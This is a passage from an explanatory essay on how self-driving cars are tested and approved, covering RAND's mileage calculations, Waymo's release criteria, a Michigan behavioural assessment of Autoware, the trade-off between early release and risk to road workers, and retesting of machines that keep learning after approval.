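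If an unforeseen update in June 2031 let Priya's car drive itself in city centres and created new risks for pedestrians, the period would run until June 2041. If a car keeps learning, the manufacturer and the victim could easily disagree about when many small changes added up to a substantial one.

The British Act has no such date, because the self-driving entity must ensure that the car meets the standard for as long as it is authorised. The transport secretary must report every year on how the cars are performing and can revise the safety principles at any time. A revision takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament rejects it. If a car already on the road no longer meets the revised standard, the transport secretary can restrict or withdraw its authorisation, even if the car has not hurt anyone.

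But the British standard will not rise just because the public expects more. It refers to careful and competent human drivers, who may be no better in 2033 than they are today, so the government has to decide to demand more. A European court can take higher expectations into account without waiting for a minister, but only after a person like Tom has been injured and has sued.

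## Building safety tests from what people expect

An engineer cannot tell from a phrase such as "careful and competent" which situations to test or how many failures to allow. Engineers' technical definition of safety also depends on what people will accept. ISO 26262, an international standard for the electronic systems in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Nolte, Salem and colleagues explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) that a risk is unreasonable under this standard if it is unacceptable by "valid societal or moral concepts". Engineers can measure how often a car crashes, but not whether that rate is acceptable, so every pass mark includes a judgement about what people may demand.

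People also have to decide what counts as harm. Nolte and colleagues note that many technical standards consider only physical harm, while broader definitions include damage to other things people value, as when a car handles an encounter with emergency crews poorly. Under the narrow definition, a car that drives through a closed lane and hits nobody has done no harm. Regulators face the same difficulty. The United Nations rules on automated lane keeping and the European Union's rules on automated driving both use human driving as the baseline, but according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025), it remains unclear how developers should deal with anything beyond accident statistics.

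### The miles needed to show a low death rate

The simplest test is to drive a car a long way and count the deaths. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the car would have to go.

Suppose a car has fatal crashes at the human rate of r per mile. Its chance of completing one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − r. Its chance of completing n miles is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−rn</sup> because r is tiny. For confidence C, the tester chooses n so that a car at the human rate would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

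e<sup>−rn</sup> = 1 − C, which gives n = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. Kalra and Paddock used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The official rate for 2023 was 1.26, which makes the test slightly shorter because the car is being compared with a higher death rate.

| What the test should show | Rate to beat, per 100 million miles | Miles without a death |
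|---|---|---|
| Safer than human drivers, 2016 calculation | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Safer than human drivers, 2023 rate | 1.26 | 238 million |
| More than five times as safe, 2016 calculation | 0.218 | 1.37 billion |
| More than five times as safe, 2023 rate | 0.252 | 1.19 billion |

People in the early surveys demanded cars roughly five times as safe as human drivers. But a car that was exactly five times as safe would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one death in 1.37 billion miles, so it would almost certainly fail the test. One death would not prove that a car was dangerous, but it would increase the distance needed to show that the car was safer than human drivers from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

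The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same small risk and that crashes are independent. Crashes caused by a fault in shared software are not independent, because the fault can affect several cars on the same night. The calculation also assumes that the test roads resemble the roads where people will use the car, and that the human death rate comes from comparable roads and vehicles.

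The least realistic assumption is that the software stays the same. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would take about ten months to cover 275 million miles. Any important update during those months would weaken the evidence from earlier miles. Waymo's cars have actually driven close to 275 million miles, but on many versions of the software.

### From an expectation to a pass mark

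Testers can't wait for cars to drive hundreds of millions of miles before each release, so they also have to examine particular behaviours. Keeping out of closed construction zones is a useful example, because Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into them but injured no one.

The first step is to find out what people expect. In *Being good (at driving)* (2025), Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, suggest looking in traffic law, regulations, training materials for new drivers, interviews and even casual conversations. They distinguish predictive expectations, about what drivers will do, from normative expectations, about what drivers ought to do, and add "furtherance expectations", about what drivers could do to improve the roads. After a minor freeway collision, for instance, people may predict that the other driver will flee and think that both drivers ought to pull onto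 the shoulder. It might be safer still for both to leave at the next exit, and that could become the new norm if enough people came to agree.

Experts are another source of expectations. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues approached 35 experts and interviewed the 18 who agreed. They asked what an automated car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including fairness, comfort and obedience to the law. One expert pointed out that a car that accepted no risk might never move. Another thought cars should follow local customs about who gives way, while a third wanted them to follow the law where local customs were unsafe.

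The researchers also showed the experts a video in which a car catches up with a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the traffic rules. This flexibility also matters in construction zones, where a car may have to cross a painted line to leave a closed lane.

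Twelve of the experts were academics and six worked in industry. They are good at thinking of cases, but they do not work a few feet from moving traffic. A citizen panel, in which a varied group of residents hears evidence before giving its views, could include road workers. Complaints and incident reports can reveal expectations that few people would think to mention to a researcher because they seem obvious, such as cars staying out of closed lanes.

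Next, the testers have to turn the expectation into behaviour they can observe. "Drive considerately near roadworks" is too vague to test. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (2025), an online survey, is a better model because it asked people about specific actions, such as stopping for a pedestrian, slowing down, moving aside or signalling an intention to go first. A requirement for construction zones might read: "If cones, barriers, signs or a worker close a lane, the car leaves it before the closure begins. If it cannot leave in time, it stops short of the work area. It enters only when a worker or officer directs it to."

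Nolte and colleagues show how such a requirement can expose a gap in a design. In their hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps out from between parked vehicles. The goal is to avoid hitting her, but the engineers discover that their specification omits hidden areas where a pedestrian might be. They therefore need training data in which people have labelled these areas. Engineers working on closures might similarly find that they had specified cones but overlooked the signs that close a freeway ramp.

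Testers then need a threshold. One common choice is a positive risk balance, which requires the machine to injure people less often than human drivers do. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) applies this test separately to each level of injury and leaves out crashes that other people's misconduct causes and the machine cannot prevent. It multiplies the machine's injury rate by a factor before comparing it with the human rate, so a regulator that wanted cars to be five times as safe could set the factor to five. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes another rule, called GAMAB from its French initials, which requires a new system to do at least as well overall as existing ones.

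Neither rule is easy to apply to closures, because nobody knows how often human drivers enter them. The testers can instead work backwards from the harm. If they decide that a car should hit a worker at most once in every 10 million closures it meets, and estimate that one incursion in 500 would hit a worker, the car may enter at most one closure in 20,000. The formula for miles also works for encounters, so to show this with 95 per cent confidence, the car must pass about 60,000 closures in a row without entering one.

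A simulator can produce 60,000 closures with missing cones, heavy rain or old lane markings that contradict the new ones. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a similar method, in which Waymo runs each candidate version of its software through a fixed set of simulated conflicts and scores the results for collisions and serious injuries. But a simulator may never produce a layout that its engineers have not thought of, so even a perfect score is weak evidence of how the car would handle one. Engineers also need to test the car with real cones on a test track, and then on public roads with a trained person at the wheel.

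After release, the company has to keep counting closures and incursions. A car that met the threshold would have only about a 5 per cent chance of an incursion in its first 1,000 closures, so even one would be a good reason to stop and investigate.

Monitoring may also show that the requirement is incomplete. A car can stay out of the closed lane but pass the crew at full speed, a foot from the cones. In the merging experiment in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the automated vehicles "aggressive, reckless". If road crews made similar complaints, the testers could add a speed limit and a minimum distance to the requirement and retest the car.

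### Waymo's release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo's unusually detailed account of how it approves its software, lists twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm could follow |
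| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated conflicts that other road users start |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and unduly slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios, and rates of violation |
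| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear after release |

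The specialist in charge of each method reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior managers then makes a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board decides. The board can approve a version only for some cities or conditions, limit the miles the fleet may drive, or release it to a few cars at first. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although Waymo has blocked or restricted releases because of single events.

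To assess collision avoidance, Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober human driver who is watching the conflict, which is a stricter standard than average driving. To assess predicted collisions, it combines real and simulated events and compares the result with a human crash rate.

Two of the criteria apply directly to construction zones. Under the rules-of-the-road criterion, engineers turn traffic law into testable requirements, set minimum scores, and estimate how often the car will break a rule per mile or per encounter. The field safety criterion allows Waymo to suspend all or part of its service, as it did on freeways in May 2026.

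Public expectations influence Waymo's safety tests through traffic law and the comparison with human drivers. Waymo also suggests in *Introducing Drivership* (2025), a summary of work by Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, that shared expectations of good driving can help determine whether a behavioural risk is reasonable. But the public has no formal part in the approval process. Waymo's experts propose the numerical targets, and its managers approve them. Favarò and colleagues do not publish these targets, but they say that industry and regulators will eventually have to agree on minimum benchmarks.

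Without the targets, outsiders cannot tell what went wrong before the freeway incidents. Waymo's tests may have failed to reveal that its cars would enter closures, in which case the company would need better test scenarios. Or Waymo may have expected from its tests that cars would enter closures a small number of times and considered that acceptable, in which case it would need a stricter target.

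### An outside test of driving behaviour

A team based mainly at the University of Michigan has designed a test of whether a car with no technical faults makes safe decisions around other road users. An outside body could run the test without seeing the car's software. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). In the companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), they apply it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that many researchers use.

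One half of the assessment resembles a driving test. It covers 14 skills, each tested in 33 to 99 situations of varying difficulty. To set the difficulty of a vehicle cutting in, for example, the team extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a dataset and compared how hard the car would have to brake with how hard human drivers had braked. They left out situations that were trivial or impossible. The car attempts each situation three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

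Autoware passed six of the 14 skill tests. It handled vehicles cutting in, vehicles ahead, vehicles drifting over from the next lane, stopped vehicles, traffic lights, and pedestrians on marked crossings. The table shows how often it collided in the tests it failed.

| Situation | Cases ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a marked crossing | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 71% |
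| Another vehicle turns left | 56% |
| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 46% |
| The car turns right | 32% |
| The car merges into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right | 3% |
| The car turns left across traffic | 3% |

The worst result is for the situation in which Elaine Herzberg was killed in Tempe. The assessment also records excessive caution, because a car that brakes harder than others expect may be hit from behind. Autoware overreacted in 81 per cent of the cut-ins.

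The other half of the assessment estimates a crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, copied from the university's test track, in traffic that behaved like human drivers. With only simulated human drivers on the road, the crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records.

To avoid simulating millions of uneventful miles, the team makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then corrects for this. Suppose a dangerous manoeuvre happens once every 10,000 miles in real traffic but once every ten miles in the simulator. Each crash it causes then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the car crashes in five of the 100 such manoeuvres in 1,000 simulated miles, the corrected rate is 0.005 crashes per 1,000 miles, or five per million. This technique, called importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate as long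 as the simulated traffic is otherwise realistic.

Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 332 miles, which is roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the car got stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular angle, and Autoware's developers fixed the problem after the team reported it. The car also stopped at a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because its software did not use traffic lights to predict what others would do.

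These results come from a research system, and robotaxi companies may do far better. The tests also covered only the software's decisions, because the team gave it the true positions of other road users instead of making it detect them. On the real test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten situations it faced, which involved a robotic dummy car and a dummy child. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such situations would still pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

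The Michigan team chose the skills from existing scenario libraries, without asking the public what to test, and checked them against crash records from one Michigan county, where the matching types of crash made up 63.3 per cent of the total. Public expectations influence the tests indirectly, through the comparison with human drivers and the measures of caution, which the team included partly because near misses damage public acceptance. None of the 14 skills involves a construction zone, only the traffic-light test checks obedience to traffic law, and the team left congestion out. A car could therefore pass all 14 tests and still drive into a closed lane on Route 101. Testers could add lane closures, but a method that selects situations from crash records will tend to miss violations that have not yet hurt anyone.

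### Lives lost by waiting and risks to bystanders

Adding tests takes time, and people may die in ordinary crashes while a safer car waits for approval. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, compared releasing automated cars that were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures they modelled, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands.

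A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. In it, human drivers cause 100 deaths a year on a set of trips that automated cars would take over completely as soon as they were released. The cars are 10 per cent safer than human drivers now and improve by five percentage points a year. If the government releases them now, 805 people die over the next 14 years. If it waits until they are 75 per cent safer, in the fourteenth year, 1,325 people die over the same period. The difference is larger if driving on public roads helps the cars improve faster.

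The result depends on the public allowing the cars to stay on the road. If a few shocking deaths lead to a ban after two years, the total for early release becomes 1,375, slightly worse than waiting. People reacted strongly to the single death in Tempe, so a ban is a realistic concern, although a 12-year ban is an extreme assumption.

A deeper objection is that adding up deaths ignores who bears the risk. Suppose the cars cut total deaths from 100 to 90 but raise deaths among road workers from 1 to 3. Passengers choose to ride and gain from the service, while the workers gain little and never agreed to the extra danger. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. The workers could reasonably reject a policy that tripled their risk, especially if the company could protect them by keeping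 its cars away from road closures.

This objection cannot depend on every bystander actually consenting, since that standard would rule out all cars. People already accept some danger from human drivers because they all need to travel and the same rules protect them all. The objection is strongest when a new risk falls on a particular group and is easy to avoid. In such cases a regulator can often allow the cars early and still protect the group, as California did by barring Waymo only from freeways. The dispute is harder to resolve when the only way to protect the group is to delay the whole service.

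One way to combine the two positions is to let public expectations determine which behaviours to test, and let risk analysis set the minimum standard for each. People are good at noticing what a machine ought to do, and road workers and firefighters know of situations that engineers have never met. But people find it hard to judge very small probabilities. Survey respondents said they would accept far fewer deaths from ordinary cars than actually occur, so a threshold taken directly from such answers could keep a life-saving car off the road. A minimum based on risk also protects people whom a survey overlooks, since an analyst can include the danger to night-shift road crews even if no respondent mentions them.

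Expectations also need checking. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues consider insurers that charge drivers more for braking hard. Drivers might conclude that good driving means never braking hard, although hard braking often prevents a collision. A test that simply rewarded gentle braking would make cars more dangerous.

An analyst who sets a minimum also makes moral judgements, such as which harms to count and whether one group may face more risk so that others face less. Under the ISO definition, society's moral concepts determine what risk is acceptable, so the public should have a say in these choices too, even if specialists do the arithmetic. For closures, that would mean publishing the figure of one incursion in 20,000 and the reasoning behind it, and setting a separate limit on the risk to workers. A road workers' union could then object that one worker struck in every 10 million closures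 was too many, or that the estimate of one collision in 500 incursions was too optimistic.

### Machines that change after approval

A test result applies only to the version tested. Waymo's cars once waited behind a stopped delivery truck if passing it meant crossing a double line. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), they now go round it, as a human driver would, and Waymo has been trying to make them more "confidently assertive". Many of the experts who watched the cyclist video might approve of this change. But a car that is now more likely to cross a painted line might also be more likely to pass a row of cones, and only a new test would show whether it is.

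In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo says it repeats its review before releasing a safety-relevant software update, entering a new area or introducing a new type of vehicle. Regulators examine some of these changes too. A Waymo filing to California's utilities commission shows that the state's motor vehicle department approved a new vehicle model and, in November 2025, an amended set of operating conditions.

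Safety tests built from what people expect work when a company releases software in distinct versions, but a robot that keeps learning has no obvious release date. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on human-shaped robots that improve from their own experience at work. Most humanoid robots still stop learning before they leave the laboratory, and safety standards assume that a machine's behaviour stays the same after certification. For a robot that keeps changing, the survey treats each update as the thing that needs approval.

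Nguyen and colleagues propose several safeguards. A limit on the size of each update makes a bad one easier to detect and reverse. The robot then tests the update in simulation. One check ensures that the robot has not become worse at any protected safety skill, and another compares its new goals with what its operators and users want. Throughout, people can pause learning, restore an earlier version and lock critical parts of the software. The researchers know of no humanoid robot that enforces the check on protected skills, and no standard benchmark yet measures how safely such robots change.

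An average score cannot replace the check on protected skills. The survey measures forgetting as the average drop from a robot's best past performance on each skill. Suppose an update leaves 19 of a robot's 20 skills intact, but the robot now stops only 50 per cent of the time when a child touches it, down from 100 per cent. The average drop is only 2.5 percentage points. A car's overall crash rate could also hide a new weakness at construction zones.

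The simulation can also become unreliable as the robot's body changes. If a worn hand grips less firmly than the simulated one, the robot may approve an update that makes it drop things. After someone replaces the hand, Nguyen and colleagues would allow only small changes to how the robot grasps until it has gathered new experience.

In practice, these are the main changes that should lead to a retest.

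| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Software that affects behaviour | Cars begin to cross double lines | The new behaviour and every protected one, including closures |
| A new place or type of road | A service expands from city streets to freeways | Closures at freeway speeds, with local signs and layouts |
| A new or worn part | A different camera, or a replaced robot hand | Detection, braking or grip |
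| Evidence from use | A car enters a closed lane | That layout and similar ones |
| A new law or expectation | Road crews demand that cars pass more slowly | The written requirement, and then the car |

Nolte and colleagues argue that if evidence from use shows that engineers underestimated a risk, it must lead to a new assessment, and that in severe cases the company should ground the fleet until it has fixed the problem. This requires monitoring that can show when an original assumption was wrong. In an earlier paper, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo likewise described using monitoring to check whether its cars met the measures on which it had based their approval.

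Small changes can add up to a large one that tests miss. Suppose each update makes a car 1 per cent more likely to enter a closed lane than the version before, a difference too small for most tests to detect. After 70 updates, the car is twice as likely to do so. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one regulators originally approved, as well as with the one just before it.
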